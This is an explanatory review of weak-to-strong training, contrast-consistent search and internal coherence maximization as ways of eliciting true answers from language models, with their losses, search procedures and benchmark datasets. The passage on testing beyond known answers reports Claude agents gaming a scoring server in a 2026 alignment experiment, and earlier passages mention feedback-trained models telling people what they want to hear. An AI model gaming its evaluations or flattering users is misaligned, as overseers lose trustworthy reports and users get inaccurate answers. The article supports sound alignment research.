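# Datasets shared by weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation of language models

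## Three ways to get true answers from a model without reliable labels

Weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation both try to get correct answers from a language model when nobody can supply reliable answers to train it on. In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the error-prone labels of a less capable supervisor, and researchers hope it ends up better than that supervisor. In unsupervised elicitation, researchers try to get a model to apply what it already knows to a task without any outside labels. Latent-knowledge probing, a slightly older line of work, reads answers from a model's internal activations instead of its output text, and it is a form of unsupervised elicitation when it uses no labels. The research aims at tasks beyond human ability, but most of the testing uses old datasets whose answers people settled years ago. Each question in these datasets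 has two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a claim is true or false.

### Terms

The yes-no question "Is 22+59=237?" can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which began the probing line of research.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". Given "Is 22+59=237?", it might continue with "No" or with another sum, since either could follow on a worksheet. To predict text, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Every layer produces such a list for the question mark in "Is 22+59=237?", for example. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to the activations.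 It could take the list for "Is 22+59=237? No" and return 0.9 as the probability that this answer is true.

Fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged, while fine-tuning trains it further on examples with answers, such as two thousand solved sums, and shifts its weights towards answers of that kind. Prompting changes only the input. A zero-shot prompt contains just the question, while a few-shot prompt puts some answered examples before it ("Is 3+4=7? Yes").

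The gold label is the answer the dataset counts as correct, which is "No" in this example. A weak label comes from an error-prone supervisor that is smaller or less capable. For example, a small model with poor arithmetic might label the sum "Yes".

Researchers in all three lines also write about what a model "knows", in a fairly modest sense. Burns and colleagues assume only that a small probe fitted to the activations with gold labels would score well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the strong model on gold labels and treats the resulting score, the ceiling, as everything the model knows about the task. On a subset of the 2023 language datasets, a linear probe with gold labels averaged 72% accuracy and fine-tuning with gold labels averaged 82%, so the amount a model "knows" depends on how one extracts it. Both measures require gold labels,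 so researchers can't use either on a task that nobody can answer.

### The problem they share

A base model imitates human writing, which includes false statements. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the page of a research project that builds on the 2022 probing work, notes that the most likely continuation of a text is therefore not always the most truthful one. Developers usually correct for this with human feedback. People compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

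Training on human ratings works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a rater cannot spot an error, training rewards the error. OpenAI's 2023 paper announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, gives the example of a future model that writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code that even experts would struggle to understand. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a plain summary of their own method, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the likely result as models that tell people what they want to hear. Something like this may already happen on a small scale. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Larger models are unlikely to fix this by themselves. Burns and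 colleagues argued in 2022 that the fault lies in what the training rewards, so a more capable model will pursue the same flawed target more effectively.

All three lines of work assume that a model that has read an enormous amount of text probably already has the relevant information, so a method only has to elicit it. This assumption can fail, because a probe works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and actually does so while processing the statement. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) lists both conditions among its limitations and states that it is unclear when they hold.

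### The three lines

Label-free probing for latent knowledge dates from December 2022, when Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, of UC Berkeley and Peking University, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS answers yes-no questions from a model's activations alone, using neither labels nor the model's outputs. It avoids the outputs because a model that imitates people repeats their mistakes. The method writes each question out twice, once with each answer, and fits a probe that must give the two versions confident and opposite scores. Across ten datasets, it beat zero-shot prompting by four percentage points on average. Burns and his co-authors also tried to separate what a model outputs from what it knows, by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. In one model, UnifiedQA, this cut zero-shot accuracy by 9.5 points but did not reduce the accuracy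 of CCS. The result suggests that a model's outputs and knowledge can differ, but correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model merely by being unusual. The wider problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, a name from a 2022 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They posed it as a worst-case theoretical question, and Burns and his co-authors made it possible to study by experiment.

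Weak-to-strong training came a year later, in December 2023, from OpenAI's Superalignment team, in a paper whose first two authors were Burns and Pavel Izmailov. They wanted to study how people could supervise superhuman models before any such models existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. The small model first trains on gold labels, then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the large base model fine-tunes on those labels. The large model could have learned to reproduce the mistakes, but it usually did better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the large model closes. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, PGR was typically about half on language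 tasks. On the data that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually only about a tenth.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, fine-tuned a base model on labels it had generated itself, without a separate supervisor. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and which breaks no simple logical rule, such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. On two of their three main benchmarks, training on these labels matched training on gold labels. The team also used the approach to build a reward model for a Claude assistant without human preference labels. People still have to write the task description, such as "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and check that the model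 has interpreted it as intended.

Easy-to-hard generalization is closely related to weak-to-strong training. Researchers train a model on easy examples with trusted labels and rely on it for harder ones. Unlike in weak-to-strong training, the labels are reliable, but they are for easier questions than the ones that matter.

The papers share several authors. Collin Burns is first author of the 2022 and 2023 papers and a co-author of the 2025 ICM paper, and Jan Leike worked on the 2023 and 2025 papers. Fabien Roger co-authored the ICM paper and also the two 2026 papers that question how much we can learn from the kind of test it uses.

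### How the lines describe their relation

The two lines of work share many researchers, who unsurprisingly describe them as related. Wen and colleagues call unsupervised elicitation a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weak human supervision to draw out a strong model's abilities. Their method ignores the weak supervision altogether. Two years earlier, the OpenAI team had presented its weak-to-strong setup as a general way to study honesty and the elicitation of latent knowledge. The team cited CCS as related work and suggested logical consistency, which CCS relies on, as a sign of good generalization that can be checked without gold labels. The two lines of work have since come to share more vocabulary. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats weak-to-strong training as making knowledge from pretraining more prominent, which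 elicits latent knowledge without needing to teach new abilities.

"Special case" is a fair description of the goal, but it fits the experiments less well because the methods receive different amounts of outside help. A weak supervisor in the 2023 setup has trained on gold labels, so its own labels carry a good deal of information about the right answers, despite their errors. CCS and ICM receive no such signal. They also have no supervisor whose score could serve as the bottom of the gap, so PGR has no natural starting point. Wen and colleagues instead report plain accuracy, alongside results for zero-shot prompting and training on gold labels. Canavan and colleagues group CCS and ICM together under unsupervised elicitation, with easy-to-hard generalization as the alternative. That grouping is probably more useful for comparing how much help each method had.

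### Withholding known answers

Researchers cannot yet test any of these methods on tasks beyond human ability, because nobody could grade the results. They simulate the situation by taking a task with known answers, hiding those answers from the method, and then checking its answers against the gold labels. Canavan and colleagues describe this setup most explicitly. During training, a method may not use the hard task's gold labels or even the proportion of them that are "true". They then score the method on a separate test set with labels that, they note, a real task of this kind would not have.

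Gold labels are hard to hide completely, because researchers have them at hand and look at scores while they develop a method. The OpenAI team acknowledged that they had checked weak-to-strong performance against gold labels many times during development, and as a safeguard they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks. They also found that using gold labels to stop training when accuracy peaked, which they call cheating, raised PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points over training to the end.

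CCS's scoring also depends on the correct answers, but to a smaller degree. The fitted probe splits statements into two groups, but nothing in its training determines which group is the true one. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) scores both possibilities and reports the better result, though it also describes a way to identify the true group without labels in principle.

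Wen and colleagues at first distrusted their own results, which looked suspiciously close to those from training on the real labels. They repeated the experiment on different datasets and ran the method from a new file with the labels deleted, and one co-author replicated the findings with separate code on a different base model. These checks make an accidental leak of the label column unlikely, but the method is not easy to reproduce. When Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code on one of the datasets for *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, the accuracy of the labels it produced rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They considered it unfair to report the peak, because a user whose task has no gold labels would have no way of knowing when to stop.

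### From known answers to unknown ones

Suppose that a method passes, with the answers properly hidden. What can anyone then infer about a task whose answers nobody knows?

There is reason to hope that methods that use no human labels will work as well on questions people cannot answer as on questions they can. But the two kinds of question may differ for the model. The OpenAI team worried that their models had probably seen many of the test tasks during pretraining, for instance on internet forums, whereas superhuman knowledge might never appear in text and could be harder to elicit. They also expected future models to be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make a human supervisor's errors easier to copy than a small model's errors are today. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple techniques they tested to elicit superhuman knowledge from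 very powerful base models. Such techniques could instead elicit a human belief that is consistent and prominent but wrong.

One partial solution is to use a task that people do badly even though the answers are on record. Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. Their human annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, which matched training on gold labels. This is better evidence than a result on another sentiment dataset, because the method went beyond what human supervisors could have taught the model. But the researchers could measure this accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

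A method that works on one task people can mark does not always work on another. In a 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong training, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week improving known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A group of Claude agents, with access to a server that scored their attempts, then reached 0.97. Anthropic's technical account of the same work adds that the agents sometimes gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

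## How each method turns two-answer questions into predictions

CCS, weak-to-strong training and ICM can all label the film review "I loved this movie" as positive or negative, but they start from different information and optimize different quantities. Much of their design is meant to prevent the model from copying a supervisor's mistakes or giving every question the same answer.

### Contrast-consistent search

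CCS compares two versions of each question, each with a different answer. In an example from Burns and colleagues, one version answers "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?" with "positive" and the other answers it with "negative". The two texts form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻, and exactly one of them is true. The answers can be any two that exclude each other, such as "yes" and "no" or two possible endings of a story.

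The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each, normally in the last layer. By then the model has processed the question and the proposed answer.

The activations for the two texts differ because one text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and because one is true and the other false. The probe needs to pick up the difference in truth, but it could easily pick up the difference in the last word instead. Burns and colleagues therefore take the activations of all the texts that end in "positive" and subtract their average from each, then do the same for the texts that end in "negative". They also rescale the activations, which matters less.

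A simplified model shows why the subtraction works. Suppose the activations for a text ending in "positive" are the sum of a part w, which comes from that word, and a part that is +t if the text is true and −t if it is false. If half of the reviews are positive, +t and −t cancel in the average, so the average is w and subtracting it leaves +t or −t. But if every review were positive, every text ending in "positive" would be true. The average would then be w + t, and subtracting it would remove t as well as w. CCS therefore assumes class balance (equal numbers of examples with each answer) before any training begins. Canavan and colleagues make a similar argument about training sets in which every claim is wrong, although their probes did better on such data than the argument predicts.

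The probe itself is linear:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of normalized activations, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p(x) can serve as the probability that the text x is true. Training changes only θ and b. It does so by minimizing a loss, which is a number that measures how far the probe is from having the desired properties. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the scores of the two texts, the loss for one question has two parts:

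consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of the two texts gets a probability of 0. CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all questions.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the text ending in "positive" and 0.2 to the text ending in "negative". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A few other pairs of scores show why CCS needs both parts:

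| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe trained only on the consistency loss could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every text, and one trained only on the confidence loss could do so by labeling every text false. The first and last rows have the same total but opposite answers, so CCS alone cannot identify which group is true.

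Training starts from random weights and makes 1,000 passes over the data. Burns and colleagues repeat it ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can pick without labels. To answer a question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both estimate the probability that the answer is "positive". If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "positive".

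Neither formula refers to truth, so any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair would get as low a loss as truth does. Burns and colleagues assume that few features in a language model other than truth are both consistent under negation and confident.

### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also describe a variant that needs no loss function. For each question, they subtract one list of normalized activations from the other, φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻). The two texts are almost identical, and the normalization should have removed the effect of the last word, so the difference should mostly reflect which text is true. In the simplified model above, the difference is +2t for a positive review and −2t for a negative one.

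Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. The method splits the questions into two groups by whether their position along that direction is above or below zero. As with CCS, the method does not determine which group corresponds to which answer.

This variant's weakness is that the spread along a direction is partly arbitrary. A network could use larger numbers for one feature and shrink them again in the next layer without changing its behaviour. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues also tried searching for a direction along which the points form two tight, well-separated clusters. This version minimizes the sum of the variances of the points below zero and the points above zero, divided by the variance of all the points. Rescaling a direction doesn't change this ratio.

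Later studies sometimes modify these methods. For both CCS and PCA, for example, Canavan and colleagues project the two sets of activations onto the probe's direction and use the difference as a truth score, instead of averaging probabilities. They also include a probe with a random direction as a baseline, which shows how much of the performance comes from the contrast pairs and normalization alone.

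### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training uses no contrast pairs, and it changes the model itself. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI split each dataset in half and keep related items, such as answers to the same question, in the same half. Otherwise the small model could train on the gold label of one answer, which would make another answer to that question unusually easy to label. The small model trains on the gold labels of the first half, then labels the second half with probabilities, such as 0.7 for "positive", for the large model to train on.

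Because the models choose between two answers instead of predicting text, the OpenAI researchers replace each model's last layer with one that has two outputs, which start with the old layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". They train for at most two passes over the data and choose when to stop by how well the model's predictions agree with the weak labels on held-out examples.

The loss is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probabilities. With w for the weak label and f for the student's output, it is

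CE(f, w) = −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f)

For any given w, the loss is smallest when f equals w. If the small model wrongly gives the film review only 0.3 for "positive", the loss for that review is smallest when the large model also outputs 0.3. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a large model that minimized the loss perfectly would give the same outputs as the small model.

Weak-to-strong training can therefore succeed only if the student fits its labels imperfectly. EleutherAI, which repeated the experiments with openly available models, compares this to Bayesian reasoning. The labels are better evidence for the small model's rough rules than for the truth, but pretraining has given the large model a stronger prior towards the truth. With limited training, the prior can outweigh the labels. This plausibly explains why the student often beats its supervisor, but it also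 implies that more training on the same labels could make the student worse. The OpenAI team observed this when the gap between the two models was large.

In data about human preferences, each item contains a conversation and two possible replies, and the task is to predict which reply a person preferred. The model scores each reply separately, and the sigmoid of the difference between the scores is the probability that the second reply is better. If the two replies swap places, the difference changes sign and the probability changes from p to 1 − p, so the predictions automatically have the consistency that CCS has to learn through a loss.

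The OpenAI team also tried a method they call bootstrapping, which splits a large gap in model size into smaller steps. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. The chess experiments used two intermediate models. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting has a similar name but involves only one model.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

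Plain fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the student towards its supervisor's errors. To counteract this, Burns and colleagues add a second term, which reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here h is a hardened version of the student's current prediction. It is 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The weight α determines how much the student's own view counts. The same loss can also be written with a single target:

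L = CE(f, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

In the film review example, the weak label is still 0.3. If the student currently outputs 0.8 and the threshold is 0.6, then h is 1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training now pushes the student slightly further towards the right answer, whereas plain fine-tuning would have pulled it down to 0.3. When the student is confidently wrong and the weak label is right, training also pushes the student towards its own answer, which makes it more wrong.

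Early in training, the student's predictions have had little chance to adapt to the task, so α starts at 0. It rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels dominate at first, and the student's own predictions count for more as α rises.

For each batch of 32 examples, the researchers set the threshold t so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it. Suppose a smaller batch contained four reviews, for which the student outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would harden all four predictions to 1, and training would push the student towards calling every review positive. The adaptive threshold falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so the hardened predictions are 1, 1, 0 and 0. These depend only on the order of the student's predictions, so a general lean towards "positive" has no effect on them.

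This step builds in the assumption that half of the gold labels are positive, which was correct for the balanced OpenAI datasets. For unbalanced data, the researchers recommend estimating the proportion from the weak model's predictions. They report that the balancing made little difference for most model-dataset pairs but a significant one in a few settings. They also report that some simpler confidence losses did badly on highly unbalanced data or without the balancing. EleutherAI processes one example at a time, so it uses the median of the latest 32 predictions as the threshold.

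EleutherAI tested another way to encourage confidence, without hardening, in which the extra term becomes the entropy of the student's output. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The OpenAI team tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities for each answer. For a weak label of 0.3 and a student output of 0.8, this gives 0.24 for "positive" and 0.14 for "negative", or about 0.63 for "positive" after rescaling. The product needs no threshold or comparison within a batch, but it did worse than the main confidence loss in early experiments.

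### Confidence in CCS and in weak-to-strong training

Canavan and colleagues describe the confidence losses of weak-to-strong training as similar to the unsupervised techniques in their own study. Both CCS and the auxiliary confidence loss push predictions away from 0.5 without gold labels, assuming that a model with the relevant knowledge will separate the examples clearly. If confidence were the only requirement, a CCS probe could call every text false, and a student with a fixed threshold could call every review positive. To prevent this, both methods rely on class balance, CCS when it subtracts averages and weak-to-strong training when it sets the threshold.

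In early experiments, the OpenAI team added the term −(p − 0.5)², which is lowest when p is 0 or 1, to the loss when training linear probes on weak labels. This helped the probes, but in full fine-tuning the term generally did worse than the main confidence loss. A probe trained this way differs from CCS mainly in using weak labels instead of contrast pairs.

The student learns from the weak labels what the task is and which answer counts as "positive". A CCS probe is only required to give the two halves of a pair opposite scores, so it can use a feature unrelated to the task without increasing its loss. A student that did the same would disagree with many of its weak labels and so have a higher loss.

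If the weight α were 1, the weak labels would disappear from the formula, and training would push the upper half of the student's predictions towards 1 and the lower half towards 0, whatever property had ordered them. This would be unsupervised, like CCS, but without the check that a statement and its negation have opposite scores. Because α starts at 0 and stays at or below 0.75, the weak labels shape the order first.

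CCS fits one weight per activation, plus a constant, and doesn't change the network, so it can only find a feature that the network already represents roughly linearly. Fine-tuning can change the activations themselves, which makes it more flexible but also gives the student far more capacity to imitate errors.

### Internal coherence maximization

ICM searches for a good set of labels without using activations. Each item is a question with a proposed answer, followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is "True" or "False". Wen and colleagues score a whole set of labels at once, and the score has two parts.

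Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The researchers put the other examples and their labels into the prompt, ask for the probability of the remaining label, and repeat this for every example. The score is the sum of the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. A label to which the model assigns 90% probability contributes −0.11, while one at 50% contributes −0.69, so a higher total means the labels fit together better. The idea is that labels are easy to predict from one another if they follow a single concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, but labels that are all "True" are also easy to predict from one another.

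A count of contradictions, I(D), is meant to rule out such solutions. Besides the rule about different answers to the same question, Wen and colleagues use an equally simple one for comparisons: reply A cannot be better than reply B while B is also better than A. (The paper describes its indicator function as a check for consistency, but the formula works as a penalty only if the function equals 1 for a contradiction.) The overall score is

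U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

This α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to the contradictions, and the researchers start with a value of 50. It is unrelated to the α in the confidence loss.

They illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
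4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are sixteen ways to label four statements as true or false. Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four possibilities. Two of these follow no single concept, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. In one of them, honesty and hacking unit tests (cheating to get a program past its automatic checks) are labelled the more harmless options. The other two, "false, true, false, true" and its reverse, have a clear pattern. The model has learned what "harmless" means and assigns statements 2 and 4 a higher probability of being true than false, so "false, true, false, true" gets the highest score.

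The rule about opposite labels imposes the same constraint as the consistency loss in CCS, but on finished labels instead of probabilities. A CCS probe has no basis for preferring a set of answers to its exact reverse, whereas ICM in the example chooses between them using the model's understanding of the words in the task. This means that ICM depends on the model's outputs, which CCS was designed to avoid.

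Trying every possible labelling is out of the question for a dataset of realistic size, since even 100 examples have 2¹⁰⁰ of them. ICM uses an approximate search based on simulated annealing, a technique that mostly accepts improvements but sometimes accepts a step backwards, and does so less and less often over time. The search runs as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
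2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that are related to labelled ones have a much higher chance of selection.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of all the other labels.
4. Repair any contradictions that this causes.
5. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If it falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
6. Lower the "temperature" T slightly and return to step 2.

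The search starts with eight labels because the model has too little context to understand the task with no labels, and the search tends to get stuck if every example starts with a random label.

The repairs matter more than the penalty in the formula. As written, the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so each pair lowers U(D) by 2. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.5 to 0.6 increases U(D) by about 9 when α is 50. A search that relied on the score alone would readily accept a contradiction to make labels slightly more predictable, and Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U(D) left many contradictions in place. Their repair step tries every allowed combination of labels for a contradictory pair and keeps the one with the best score. If a new label is right but contradicts earlier mistakes, the search can therefore correct the mistakes before it decides whether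 to keep the new label.

The formula also affects the order in which examples enter the set. Every logarithm in P(D) is negative, so adding a label lowers the score unless it makes the other labels more predictable. If the other labels stay equally predictable, a label to which the model assigns 90% probability has a 59% chance of acceptance at the starting temperature of 10, while a label at 55% has only a 5% chance. By the 300th step, the temperature has fallen to about 1.5, and even the label at 90% has only a 3% chance. This fits the researchers' remark that a high α can lead the search to reject too many labels, in which case they reduce α to 20 or 30. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that the rejections also let the model label easy questions before hard ones.

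The search produces a labelled dataset. To answer new questions, Wen and colleagues either put as many of the labelled examples as possible into a prompt or fine-tune the model on the dataset. With fine-tuning, the model trains on its own labels, just as a weak-to-strong student trains on its supervisor's.

The main practical problem is that the model has to score every existing label again to evaluate one new label, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H200 chips. The prompt also has to hold all the labelled examples, which is impractical when each one is thousands of tokens long.

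For the Claude assistant, Wen and colleagues therefore used a different version. It first labels all the examples and divides them into several parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a model on the labels of the other parts and uses that model to relabel the part. Within each group of related answers, it keeps the most confident label and adjusts the rest to agree with it. The process then repeats. This version never calculates U(D) or rejects a step, so it is closer to repeated self-training with a consistency rule than to annealing.

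### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues wondered which parts of ICM actually do the work, and they tested simpler methods that contain only some of them. The most important is bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which a model's answers from one round become the examples in the next round's prompt:

1. Ask the model about a random subset of the questions with no examples in the prompt.
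2. Take eight of these questions with the model's answers, half of them "True" and half "False", and put them into a prompt as solved examples.
3. Use such prompts to label a new subset.
4. Put up to 128 of the new answers into the prompts for the test questions.

Canavan and colleagues compute a truth score by subtracting the log probability the model assigns to "False" as the next token from the log probability it assigns to "True". The model's answer depends on this difference.

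The first round of answers can be quite poor, but the second can still improve on it because solved examples show the model the format and subject of the task even when their labels are random. Later rounds then have better examples to work from. Bootstrapping doesn't explicitly score mutual predictability, but each new label depends on earlier ones, which tends to make the labels more predictable from one another.

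Like CCS and the confidence loss, this method has a built-in assumption about class balance, because half of the examples in each prompt are "True". ICM's formula doesn't impose a particular proportion. But when the task is to compare two replies, the data contain both "A is better" and "B is better", and exactly one must be true, so the labels are automatically balanced.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried two additions. In the "confident" version, only the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" answers out of 512 can serve as examples, which imitates ICM's preference for easy questions. The "consistent" version repairs contradictory labels between rounds. When a school mathematics problem has several proposed solutions, it finds the one with the highest truth score. If that score is above zero, that solution and any others with the same numerical answer get the label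 "True", and the rest get "False". Otherwise, all of them get "False". On TruthfulQA, the groups of answers checked for contradictions came from the gold labels, as in the ICM experiments, which leaks information about the answers.

The computation bootstrapping needs grows linearly with the number of examples. With up to 128 examples per prompt, it took about 40 minutes for 1,000 questions, while ICM took hours for 256 questions from the same dataset, so Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their comparison. In a version with fine-tuning, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512 with its updated weights.

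### What each method receives

All these methods use the questions and some wording of the task. In weak-to-strong training, gold labels also affect the student indirectly, because its supervisor was trained on them. The table shows the other inputs and whether each method changes the model.

| Method | Weak labels | Contrast pairs | Groups of related answers | Activations | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
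| CCS | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, only a separate probe |
| Top principal component | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weak-to-strong training, with or without the confidence loss | Yes | No | Only to keep related items in the same half | No | Yes |
| ICM, original version | No | No | Yes, to find and repair contradictions | No | None during the search, optional afterwards |
| ICM, version for the Claude assistant | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, in every round |
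| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | No | No | Only in the "consistent" version | No | None, except in the fine-tuning version |

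## Which datasets the studies used and how they converted them

CCS, weak-to-strong training and ICM all work on questions with two possible answers, but many of the datasets in these studies originally had a different format. AG-News sorts news articles into four topics, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with numerical answers, and TruthfulQA offers several right and wrong answers to each question. Researchers have to convert such data, and they also choose how many items to keep, how to balance the answers and which items to train on. These choices differed across the three lines of work, so two papers can report results on the same dataset from different tests.

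### Three lists with little in common

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI listed 22 for weak-to-strong training, counting four parts of the ETHICS benchmark separately. Wen and colleagues ran their main ICM experiments on four. The table groups all these datasets by what the model has to judge.

| What the model judges | CCS (2022) | Weak-to-strong training (2023) | ICM (2025) |
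|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is positive or negative | IMDB, Amazon polarity | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment | – |
| The topic of a text | AG-News, DBpedia-14 | – | – |
| Whether one text implies or answers another | RTE, QNLI | ANLI R2 | – |
| Yes-no questions about a passage | BoolQ | BoolQ | – |
| Everyday common sense | PIQA, COPA, Story-Cloze | PIQA, HellaSwag, Social IQa, MCTACO | – |
| Other reading comprehension | – | CosmosQA, DREAM, QuAIL, MultiRC | – |
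| Science questions | – | SciQ, OpenBookQA, QuaRTz | – |
| Grammar, paraphrase and word meaning | – | CoLA, PAWS, WiC | – |
| Moral scenarios | – | ETHICS (justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism) | – |
| Answers that may repeat a common misconception | – | – | TruthfulQA |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | – | – | GSM8K-verification |
| Which of two replies is better | – | – | Alpaca |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | – | Blog Authorship Corpus |

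Only BoolQ and PIQA are in both of the first two lists. BoolQ pairs a yes-no question with a passage, and PIQA describes a practical goal and offers two ways to achieve it. ICM's four datasets are in neither list, so the three lines of research had no dataset in common at the start.

Readers cannot compare the results of the first two papers, even on BoolQ and PIQA. The OpenAI team replaced the dataset names in its plots of the weak-to-strong results with numbers in a random order, for confidentiality. One of the 22 panels shows BoolQ, but readers cannot tell which. The team also tuned its training settings on eight of the numbered datasets, which may have included BoolQ or PIQA. Of the six models on which Burns and colleagues tested CCS in 2022, UnifiedQA had already been trained on BoolQ, and T0 had been trained on every dataset in their list except RTE.

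The studies' types of task overlap more than their datasets do. For example, both early papers include film reviews, one from IMDB and the other from SST-2, and both include tasks on whether one text implies another. Results on these tasks can be compared only loosely, since the texts differ in length, source and difficulty.

Some of the data is not in the table, including the OpenAI team's ChatGPT preference data and chess puzzles, in which the model must produce the best move. Wen and colleagues also created a set of poem pairs to show where ICM fails, and used 5,000 pairs of replies to train the reward model for their Claude assistant.

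### How the overlap grew

The code OpenAI released probably matters as much for later work on weak-to-strong training as the list in the paper. The code covers five datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA, Amazon polarity and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. It includes Amazon polarity, which is not among the paper's 22 datasets, and leaves out PIQA, which is. A researcher who starts from the code therefore shares BoolQ and Amazon polarity with the CCS paper, instead of BoolQ and PIQA.

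EleutherAI used a much longer list of 25 datasets. Its researchers took all 22 from the 2023 paper, made two versions of SciQ and added two other datasets. Both versions of SciQ contain the same science questions, but only one includes the supporting evidence, which the model can use to find the answer. Without the evidence, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

On four of the 25 datasets (OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets), the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling all reached an AUROC above 0.999, which left no gap for the student to close. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random true item above a random false one. EleutherAI reported its other results on the remaining 21 datasets. A nearly perfect score on moral scenarios is surprising for a supervisor with only half a billion parameters, and the conversion may have left some clue to the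 answers in the text.

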